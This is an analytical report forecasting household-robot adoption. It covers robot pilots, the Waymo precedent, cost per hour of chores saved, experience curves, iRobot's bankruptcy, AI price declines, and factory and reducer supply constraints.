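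But Agility earned only $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Nexithon Technologies adds that the company's main customer had three robots, and that customers had publicly confirmed only one deployment. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but it comes from a single related party and deliveries won't start until 2027. Amazon began testing Digit in 2023. If three years of tests had shown that the robot saved warehouses a lot of money, outside customers would probably have bought more than a few. Some may be waiting for the next model, which Agility has designed to work alongside people.

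These records favour specialised machines over humanoids, and they make it less likely that factory work will produce a robot ready for homes. A company can profit from a robot that does one job at one workstation, so it has little reason to pay for one that can do thirty jobs in an unfamiliar house. Factory work does help improve motors, hands and durability, which home robots also need.

### Why residents stopped using a robot barista

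Reliability affects whether people keep using a robot as well as whether the work gets done. Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Coffees*, placed a "Robo-Barista", a talking robot head connected to a coffee machine, in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England. A resident scanned a card, ordered by voice and put a mug in the machine, and the robot chatted about local history and the day's activities. Each resident could have one free coffee a day for about five weeks.

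The robot served 44 coffees to 32 people. Twenty-three of them used it once, and nobody had more than four coffees. If all 32 had taken their free coffee every day, they would have had more than 1,000.

Some residents didn't drink much coffee, but many of the reasons for the robot's limited use were practical. The robot and the residents struggled to hear each other at lunchtime. One resident never got a coffee because the robot couldn't hear him, and another removed the cup too early. The coffee was lukewarm at first, and the machine broke down in the second week. The menu offered espresso and macchiato, but a staff member said the residents knew two types of coffee, "black and white". One resident missed talking to a human.

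The robot was also supposed to give the bistro staff more time with residents. Instead they had to restart it, repeat what it said and help people with the small text on its tablet. One staff member went back to making coffee by hand because it was quicker.

The study is small, with exit interviews from only five residents and two staff, and a talking head with a coffee machine is very different from a household robot. People who have paid $20,000 would also try harder to make the machine work than people who were offered a free coffee. But the study illustrates the difference between trying a robot and adopting it. A household robot has to be less trouble than doing the chore, every time the owner considers using it. If it needs reminders, rescues and a tidy floor, the owner may stop using it even if it folds laundry well, and it would still appear in sales figures as a robot in use.

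### What robotaxis have in common with household robots

Robotaxis have the longest record of any robot in moving from demonstrations to public service in places that weren't rebuilt for them. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In October 2015, one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Waymo launched a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, at first with employees behind the wheel, and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020.

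Waymo expanded slowly at first and then faster. It got permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco only in August 2023, but within two years it had also opened in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had about 2,500 cars by late 2025 and opened in more cities in 2026. In each new city, it typically maps the streets and tests the service with employees before opening to the public.

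Waymo's cars still get human help. When a car has trouble with roadworks, for instance, a remote assistant can answer a query from its software or suggest a route, but the software keeps driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. NEO's Expert Mode and Tau's bed-making need one operator per robot.

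Two lessons probably apply to household robots too. Companies can start with an easy area and widen it as evidence accumulates, so a household robot could begin by folding towels in single-storey flats. A serious accident can also stop a whole fleet. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

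The technical problem is quite different, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Driving is also easier to practise in simulation, and it is a single skill that works in much the same way on every street in a city. Waymo can map a street once and use the map for thousands of passengers, while a robot maker's knowledge of one family's kitchen is of little use in the house next door.

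Homes are easier than streets in one respect. A car at 60 kilometres an hour can't wait for a remote assistant to decide whether to brake, so it has to be extremely safe before it can operate without a driver. A robot holding a towel can usually stop, so it could work unsupervised with much less reliability than robotaxis needed.

### From demonstration to unsupervised service

Waymo gave its first ride without a driver in 2015. It took five years from then to open a driverless service to the public, and about ten to reach 2,500 cars. The 2015 ride was a complete journey without help, so the closest equivalent for a household robot would be a full day of varied chores in an unfamiliar home without an operator. No robot had publicly done this by December 2026.

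If one did so in 2027 and then progressed at Waymo's pace, households in one area could hire unsupervised robots in 2032, and a few thousand would be in use by 2037. A tenth of American households is about 13 million. Robot makers would have to expand production far faster than Waymo expanded its fleet to approach that number in the 2030s.

Waymo is only one company, so its history is weak evidence for a forecast, and there are good reasons to expect household robots to spread faster than robotaxis did. Developers now have much better AI than Waymo had in 2015. Makers can sell their robots instead of operating every one themselves, and harmless chores need less proof of safety. Narrow machines have already spread faster, as DYNA's 200,000 towels in three months suggest.

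The companies' dates are still probably too early. Tau's plan to do without remote technicians by 2028 or 2029 gives it two or three years to automate work that its robots mostly can't yet do alone. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, but Tesla didn't carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. Waymo's cars could already complete a journey alone in 2015, and Waymo spent most of the next five years on rare situations, safety evidence and operations. An AGI that arrived tomorrow could help with all of that work, but developers would still have to run robots for many hours in real homes to find out what goes wrong there.

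## Prices, cost curves and the spread of earlier household machines

Even a household robot that worked without supervision would reach few homes if it cost too much. The most useful measure of its price is the cost per hour of housework saved, because owners can compare it with a cleaner's hourly rate. By this measure, the robots of 2026 could be good value in rich countries, but only if they did several hours of chores a week with little help.

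### The cost of an hour saved

1X offers its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or for $499 a month. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that subscribers must commit to six months, so the cheapest way to try the robot costs about $3,000. If NEO saved its owner ten hours a week, or 43.3 hours in an average month, the subscription would cost about $11.50 per hour saved.

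Market Business News points out that maintenance, supervision and the time spent correcting failures also belong in the calculation. A fuller formula is:

**cost per hour saved = (price per month + repairs + operators' wages) ÷ (4.33 × (weekly hours of chores done − weekly hours spent supervising))**

"Hours of chores done" means the time a person would have needed for the same work, however long the robot takes. The table applies the formula to some invented cases:

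| Case | Cost per month | Net hours saved per week | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subscription, ten hours of chores | $499 | 10 | $11.50 |
| Subscription, five hours of chores | $499 | 5 | $23.00 |
| Subscription, twenty hours of chores | $499 | 20 | $5.80 |
| Ten hours of chores, three hours of supervision | $499 | 7 | $16.50 |
| Ten hours of chores, two hours of remote help at $20 an hour | $672 | 10 | $15.50 |
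| Bought for $20,000, lasts three years | $556 | 10 | $12.80 |
| Bought for $20,000, lasts five years, $3,000 of repairs | $383 | 10 | $8.80 |

Repairs affect the cost of owning a robot less than its lifespan does. Neo's purchase price includes a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, so most of an owner's repair bills would come after the third year. Renting shifts the risk of those bills to the maker, which is one reason Rivière and Denain expect renting to make robots more accessible.

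Reliability affects the cost of each hour saved much more than any of these expenses do. In the earlier example of a family with 20 chores a day, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time saves 140 minutes a day, and each hour saved costs about $7. At a 56% success rate, it saves four minutes a day and each hour saved costs almost $250, an increase that no plausible hardware discount would offset.

Remote operators can make up for a robot's unreliability, but they are expensive because robots are slow. If a robot took three times as long as a person, an operator would need 30 hours a week to steer it through ten hours' worth of chores. At $20 an hour, wages would come to $2,600 a month, and each hour saved would cost about $72. At $5 an hour, that cost would fall to about $27. 1X can't currently make that saving because, according to SMARTmania, its operators work in the United States.

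The customer may not see these wages on the bill. If 1X included two hours of operator help a week in its $499 subscription, it would spend more than a third of that fee on operators before paying for the robot. A low launch price is therefore weak evidence that the service can stay cheap as it grows.

### Compared with a cleaner

Suppose a household cleaner costs $30 an hour in the United States and $5 an hour in Brazil. These are rough assumptions, and actual prices vary a lot by city and between agencies and self-employed cleaners.

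At $499 a month, a robot costs less than the American cleaner if it saves more than 3.8 hours of work a week. To cost less than the Brazilian cleaner, it would have to save 23 hours a week, or most of a large family's chores. If it saved ten hours, its maker would have to cut the subscription to about $217 a month to match the Brazilian price. Robots could therefore reach a tenth of homes in rich countries long before they made economic sense in most of the world.

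The comparison makes the robot look better than it is in some ways. A cleaner can scrub a shower, notice a leak, and finish in a morning what a robot might spread over three days, and the household can stop paying whenever it likes. But the robot is there every evening, when the dishes are dirty, and many people dislike having a stranger in the house, though a robot with a remote operator doesn't solve that problem.

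Most households, including many that could afford a cleaner at $30 an hour, do their own housework, so they would compare a robot with doing the work themselves. Some of them would pay $11.50 an hour for a good robot, which should make the market for robots considerably larger than the present market for cleaners. But a household that values its free time at $8 an hour wouldn't pay for a robot or a cleaner.

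### What humanoids cost to buy and to build

The cheapest humanoids already cost less than a used car. Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells its G1 for $13,500 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*), and PrimeBOT's machines start at about $3,000.

These prices are misleading because hands are among the hardest and most expensive parts to make. The basic G1 can walk but has no working fingers, so it can't empty a dishwasher. New Atlas' *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* describes an even clearer case, an $11,950 "humanoid" from Realbotix that is a talking torso without arms. The company's planned version with legs costs $59,950.

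McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators (motorised joints) in its body and another 50 in its hands. The hands therefore contain almost two-thirds of the total. Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the component cost of a typical humanoid, although those in fingers are smaller than those in hips and knees. Denain and Rivière based their parts list on a simpler robot without very dexterous hands. They note that software sometimes makes up for simple grippers, so a useful household robot may need far fewer than 50 actuators in its hands.

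Wheeled robots with arms can still be expensive, even without the cost of legs. Hello Robot launched its Stretch 3, a light one-armed machine mainly for researchers, at $24,950 in 2024. That year, Stanford researchers built the two-armed Mobile ALOHA for about $32,000. Both are low-volume products, and a factory that made 100,000 a year could presumably charge much less. Boston Dynamics' warehouse robot, also called Stretch, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, according to Rivière and Denain, but it has to lift heavy boxes all day.

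Estimates of what humanoids cost to build vary widely:

- McKinsey puts the components of a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and describes less than $20,000 as the industry's usual long-term target.
- Bank of America estimates that the components of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030, Lichtenberg reports. Western companies were spending $90,000 to $100,000 on each robot they built for pilot projects.
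- Morgan Stanley expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from about $200,000 to $50,000, but only by 2050, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

Some of the disagreement comes from where the robots are made and how capable they are. NEO's $20,000 price is well below McKinsey's range for components alone. Either NEO is a much simpler machine than most humanoids, or 1X is selling its first robots at a loss in the hope that production will become cheaper.

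Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce the cost of a robot's hardware much. Computers and control electronics account for only 10% to 15% of component cost in McKinsey's breakdown, so at least 85% would remain even if they were free. Better AI would reduce the cost of each hour the robot saves its owner, mainly by replacing remote operators and by making fewer mistakes for the owner to fix.

### The experience curve

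Products usually get cheaper as their makers gain practice. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936, and economists have since found it in many other products. In an experience curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles:

**C(n) = C₀ × (n ÷ n₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)**

Here C₀ is the cost when makers have built n₀ units in total, C(n) is the cost when they have built n units, and r is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of the total number of units built reduces the cost to 80% of its previous level, and b is about 0.322.

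Suppose a home robot costs $20,000 when the industry has made 20,000 of them, and a mass market needs a price of $5,000. The cost has to fall to a quarter, so cumulative production has to grow by a factor of 4^(1/0.322), or about 74. That comes to about 1.5 million robots. The answer depends heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Cumulative production when the cost reaches $5,000 |
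|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 4.8 | 0.56 million |
| 20% | 6.2 | 1.5 million |
| 15% | 8.5 | 7.4 million |
| 10% | 13.2 | 183 million |

A $5,000 robot that lasted three years and saved ten hours a week would cost about $3.20 per hour saved, less than the assumed price of a Brazilian cleaner. At a learning rate of 20%, the first million or so buyers would pay for most of the fall in price. At 10%, makers would have to build more robots than there are households in the United States to reach $5,000, and sell most of them for well above that price.

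Nobody has a good measurement of the learning rate for humanoids. The blog Live in the Future gives a 10% to 15% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, but this is more a rule of thumb than a measurement. Bank of America's projections allow a rough check. In them, component costs halve between 2025 and 2030, while annual shipments grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Cumulative production would then double almost seven times, which implies a learning rate of only about 10%.

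The starting number of robots is also uncertain. Wang, of the research firm Interact Analysis, reports that makers produced more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but they shipped about as many again in the first half of 2026. Starting from 40,000 robots instead of 20,000 doubles every total in the table. But if 1X learned mostly from its own production, and its cost per robot was $20,000 after the first 1,000 NEOs, it could reach $5,000 after only 74,000 at a 20% learning rate. How much makers learn from one another matters almost as much as the learning rate.

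By Wang's count, only about 10% of these robots made in 2025 do real work. Manufacturers that build robots to dance at trade fairs get practice at assembling legs, but not at building hands that last for years.

The mix of parts also limits how far a humanoid's price can fall. Many components, such as batteries and cameras, are already mass-produced for cars and phones. Doubling the number of humanoids barely changes the total number of batteries ever made, so it does little to make them cheaper. If parts like these accounted for $6,000 of a $20,000 robot and their prices stayed the same, the robot could never cost as little as $5,000, whatever the learning rate for the other parts. Force sensors have more room to fall in price, but McKinsey explains that each one needs careful calibration and that demand from carmakers does little to make them cheaper.

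Prices can also fall faster than an experience curve predicts when a new maker designs a cheaper product from scratch. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' price. The machines are not equivalent, but the cheaper one is good enough for many buyers. A plain household robot with wheels and two grippers might undercut humanoids in the same way. But prices could rise, even as each component got cheaper, if buyers reject simple robots and makers have to add better hands and more sensors.

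### Washing machines, dishwashers and robot vacuums

Earlier household machines took decades to spread. The dates for washing machines and dishwashers below are approximate and refer to American homes:

| Machine | First sold for homes | In about 10% of homes | In about half of homes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric washing machine | Around 1910 | Early 1920s | 1940s | Price, electricity, running water |
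| Electric dishwasher | 1920s | 1960s | Late 1990s | Plumbing, hot water, kitchen space, modest usefulness |
| Robot vacuum | Around 2001 | Not yet reached worldwide in 2025 | – | Does only one chore, and only part of it |

The washing machine spread fastest because it replaced one of the most exhausting jobs in the house. But an electric one needed a home with electricity, and in 1920 only about a third of American homes had it. Some families sent their washing to commercial laundries instead. A robot cleaning service such as Tau's could similarly give households the benefit of a robot before they can afford one.

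The dishwasher is a more discouraging precedent for household robots. Josephine Cochrane patented a practical one in 1886, but her early customers were mostly hotels and restaurants, partly because few homes could heat enough water for it. Later models needed a permanent place in the kitchen and a connection to the pipes, so many people got one only when they moved house or replaced the kitchen. Owners still had to scrape the dishes and load and unload the machine, so it saved less time than advertised. The same is true of a robot that folds laundry but needs someone to bring it the basket.

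A mobile robot avoids most of these obstacles. It needs a socket and some floor space, and a tenant can take it along to the next flat. Household robots could therefore spread faster than dishwashers did, if they are useful enough.

Robot vacuums avoided the same obstacles but have still spread slowly. iRobot's first Roomba cost about $200 in 2002. If it saved its owner half an hour a week for four years, it cost less than $2 per hour saved, far less than any humanoid would. Yet more than two decades later, Goraka's *iRobot Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy, Acquired by Chinese Supplier Picea Robotics* puts worldwide adoption of robot vacuums at under 10%.

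Goraka doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure, but production data make it plausible. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuums. If all of them were vacuums and each lasted five years, constant production at that rate would keep 165 million in use, enough for one in about 7% of the world's roughly 2.3 billion households. The share in the United States is higher, probably above 10%.

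Rivière and Denain are more hopeful about the same machines. Robot vacuums and lawnmowers sell well despite narrow abilities, which suggests to them that people badly want help with repetitive chores. Both readings can be right. Tens of millions of buyers a year is a large market, but most households have decided that a cheap robot isn't worth the trouble of clearing the floor, untangling hair from the brushes and keeping an ordinary vacuum for the stairs. A low cost per hour doesn't guarantee adoption when the machine saves few hours. A general household robot would save many more, so the Roomba is better evidence of how people react to inconvenience than of how large the market for a general robot would be.

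### The bankruptcy of iRobot

iRobot, the company that made robot vacuums popular, did not survive as an independent business. Rodney Brooks, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner founded it in 1990 and worked on research and military robots before turning to the home, according to Vacuum Wars' *iRobot Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy, Plans Sale to Manufacturing Partner*. The Roomba appeared twelve years after the company's founding. Miller (2025), in *iRobot Files for Bankruptcy; Assets Sold to Shenzhen Picea*, reports that investors valued iRobot at more than $4.5 billion in early 2021. By December 2025 its shares were worth $41 million in total.

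Cheaper rivals forced iRobot to cut prices and spend heavily on new technology, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection*. A planned $1.4 billion sale to Amazon collapsed during a European antitrust investigation, leaving iRobot with most of its $190 million debt. American tariffs of 46% on goods from Vietnam, where iRobot made its vacuums for the US market, then added about $23 million to its costs in 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy that December and handed control to Picea, its main manufacturer in China. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*, reports that Angle, chief executive for most of iRobot's history, blames Chinese competition above all.

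iRobot still had 42% of the American robot-vacuum market when it filed for bankruptcy, but competition had eroded its profits (Reuters, *Roomba Maker iRobot Files Bankruptcy on Tariff Impact*, 2025; Liebergall, *Roomba bites the dust*, 2025). A maker can therefore lead a market for household robots and still lose money. Competition lowered prices for buyers, but it could discourage investors from financing the expensive early part of an experience curve whose benefits go to rivals.

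A manufacturer's failure would also hurt humanoid owners more than iRobot's failure hurt Roomba owners. iRobot assured customers that their vacuums would keep working. If NEO's maker went bankrupt, the robot might lose its remote operators and software updates, and no longer be able to do most of its chores. Careful buyers might wait for an established company to sell a similar robot, which would slow adoption even if the early machines worked well.

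### How fast AI software spreads and gets cheaper

AI software has spread far faster than any of these machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to company figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Facebook took about eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

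Most of these people use ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying by December 2026, including those on business plans. The $20-a-month plan costs a twenty-fifth as much as a NEO subscription, and customers can cancel it without having to return a 30-kilogram robot.

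The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

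Batteries are a useful comparison for robots because they are a physical product whose price fell unusually far. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, a fall of about 13% a year. Bank of America's projection for humanoid components implies almost exactly the same rate. At that rate, a robot would take nearly ten years to fall to a quarter of its price, while a given level of AI performance would take six or seven months at the rate Roodman and Bye found.

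The 13-fold figure probably overstates how fast useful work is getting cheaper. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a lower rate of five- to tenfold a year and found that running the most advanced models had become more expensive, so a company that always uses the best model may see its bill rise. AI developers have also been losing money, which means investors are paying for some of the fall in prices.

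Test scores also leave out the cost of retries, checks and a person's approval. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work includes all of these, so its total price must be falling much more slowly. If a lawyer spends an hour checking a contract that an AI drafted for ten cents, cutting the price of the draft to one cent saves almost nothing. The same applies to household robots, where the owner's time can cost more than the machine.

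Weekly user counts for chatbots don't measure AGI adoption. They count someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe the same as a programmer who delegates most of a day's work to it. Today's AI also falls short of knowledge-work AGI. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

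ChatGPT's growth shows how quickly a finished AGI could reach its first users. OpenAI could offer the model to more than a billion people through an app they already open every week, if it had enough computing capacity. But the number of people who chat with an AI is very weak evidence of how much work employers would hand over to it.

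## Factories and services for robots, data centres for AI

If a company demonstrated a robot tomorrow that could do most chores in any home, at a price people would pay, it would still have to build millions of them. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI how many robots the world could make if a sudden leap in robots' abilities created almost unlimited demand.

Denain and Rivière assume that money doesn't limit the expansion and that robots don't yet help to build other robots. Most importantly, they assume that human engineers, managers and workers run it. If AGI came first and directed the expansion, their estimates could be too low.

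### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, and at that rate manufacturers would build about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because it started from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots, whose output doubles about every ten months, are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security.

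The fast trend continued in 2026. Doubling every six months implies 64,000 humanoids for the year, and the research firm Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Other counts for the first half of the year are higher than the 19,000 mentioned earlier. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026), though he may have been counting more kinds of machine.

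Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids in 2030. That is a reasonable guess unless robots suddenly become much more capable, and half a million is far too few for household robots to become common.

### How fast factories have responded to wars

To see how a leap in demand could affect output, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war suddenly made governments want far more of a product. The table gives the factor by which annual output grew each year.

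| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---:|---:|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

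In the most comparable cases, the growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Denain and Rivière apply this to a demand shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then makers are building 200,000 humanoids a year and that output is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The shock would raise annual growth to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

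Robot production may grow more slowly or more quickly than wartime production did. A government at war can order a car factory to make tanks, but a robot company has no such power. However, a machine that replaced much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors might move faster than wartime planners did. Past growth rates also don't show what a robot maker in particular could run short of.

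### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months in the United States, so Western manufacturers have a strong reason to convert plants rather than build new ones.

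Tesla has since done it slightly faster. The last Model S and Model X cars left their line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and by late October the company was building Optimus humanoids in the same space, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year, but Elon Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate, partly because engineers are still changing the design, as cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports. That timeline is probably optimistic, given Tesla's record of missed targets. The company once planned to make at least 50,000 robots in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

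Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would require 40,000 workers and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000. Those are small numbers for a large economy, so the need for factories would delay the increase in output more than it would limit its eventual size.

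The location of the factories matters because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids and the United States has begun to exclude them. In July 2026 its communications regulator barred imports of new Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots. The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* reports that the ban applies only to unreleased models, and that the regulator will probably exempt many suppliers from other countries. A humanoid capable of general housework would be a new model, though, so American households couldn't buy a Chinese one while the ban lasted and would depend on makers that build more slowly. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*.

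### Reducers

Most parts of a humanoid are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make, and batteries and wiring are no harder to find. The main exception is the reducer, a precision gearbox that slows a small motor's rotation and gives it enough force to move a robot's joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

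| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, or harmonic | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid needs all three types, so the scarcest ones cap output at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the 2025 total. The real cap is lower because industrial arms and other machines also use reducers. If makers overcame this shortage, they would next run short of torque sensors and precise position sensors at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

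Reducer production is much easier to expand than chip production because the parts have to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible.

Later reports mostly support them. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese shipments of harmonic reducers for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. At 12 per humanoid, that would supply 1.7 million humanoids if no other robots used any. The German company Schaeffler plans to start pressing harmonic reducers into shape in 2027 instead of cutting them from metal. Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides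 a bajo costo* reports that pressing takes seconds and reduces production costs by 25%. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai maker of complete robot joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expected to ship over a million in 2026. A million joints would supply 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids.

Complex hands could make the shortage worse. If most makers copied Optimus's hands, Denain and Rivière think each robot might need three times as many reducers. If all the extra reducers were harmonic, current world supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. Warehouse robots can use simple grippers, but a robot that buttons shirts may need more complex hands.

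An American factory would still depend on Asian suppliers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Réducteurs à entraînement harmonique* notes that Japanese and Chinese companies dominate the market for harmonic reducers. Musk told investors that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself, according to a transcript published by AllMind. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that in September 2026 Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce Optimus components.

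### From factory output to a tenth of homes

Taking factories and reducers together, Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, three years after the shock. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These estimates are lower than those based on wartime growth because makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

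A tenth of American homes is about 13 million. The estimates are of the production rate at the end of 2030, so far fewer robots would exist by then than the estimates might suggest. If output grew steadily from 200,000 a year, makers would have built two to three million humanoids over the three years in the "clearly achievable" case, and about 4.5 to 7.5 million in the "plausible" one.

Most of these robots would go to businesses. Epoch AI notes that a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do about 47 hours' worth of human work a week in a warehouse. The household in the earlier price comparison got ten hours' worth from its robot, so a warehouse could afford to pay much more for the same machine. Musk also expects Optimus to go to industry before households.

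The table shows when 13 million robots could be in American homes if world output doubled every year after 2030 and each robot lasted five years. The shares in the left column are guesses.

| Share of world output going to US homes | Output of 3 million a year at end of 2030 | Output of 10 million a year at end of 2030 |
|---:|---|---|
| 15% | Spring 2035 | Autumn 2033 |
| 30% | Spring 2034 | Autumn 2032 |
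| 60% | Spring 2033 | End of 2031 |

The top row is the most realistic, since the United States has only a small share of the world's households, and businesses would also compete for the robots. In its slower case, the world would be making about 61 million robots a year by 2035, roughly two-thirds of current motor vehicle production. Growth might well slow before then. Makers would also have to deliver 2.6 million robots a year to American homes to replace worn-out ones.

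All these dates assume robots become capable by the end of 2027, which looks early given the results of 2026 home trials. A later breakthrough would push the dates back, but by less than the delay in the breakthrough if makers kept building factories in the meantime.

On the most optimistic view, robots will soon be good enough to justify a huge expansion in production. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, considers a thousandfold increase from about 10,000 humanoids a year and argues that robots could quickly become a major part of the workforce. That increase would bring annual output to 10 million, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, so Todd disagrees with them less than it seems.

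### Wheels instead of legs

Replacing legs with wheels would remove most of the demand for planetary reducers, which carry the weight at the hips and knees, but the arms would need cycloidal reducers. If a wheeled robot had the same arms as Denain and Rivière's humanoid, the supply of cycloidal reducers would still cap output at 500,000 a year. Building robots with one arm would double the cap, and lighter arms with different gearing might avoid it.

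The robot's wheeled base is easy to mass-produce, as robot vacuums show. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output of wheeled robots and drones into the hundreds of millions. But makers of robotic arms, most of them for industrial use, produce far fewer units and have expanded slowly for decades. A maker of wheeled household robots could therefore expand faster than a humanoid maker, but much more slowly than a vacuum maker.

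A Chinese robot with wheels and arms might also escape the American ban, which covers humanoids and four-legged robots. That depends on how the regulator defines a humanoid.

### What homes and local services must supply

Charging is the easiest part. A robot that recharged a one-kilowatt-hour battery three times a day would use 3 kilowatt-hours daily, which an ordinary wall socket can supply in a few hours. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $16 a month. The home needs a clear space for the charger and a path to it.

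A household robot can run its AI on board, which requires expensive chips and drains the battery, or send its camera images to a data centre. A remote model can be larger, but the robot stops working properly when the internet connection fails. Anything that prevents injuries, such as stopping an arm, has to run on board. A connection also creates security risks. The American regulator justified its ban partly by warning that someone could use the robots to watch people or take control of them remotely.

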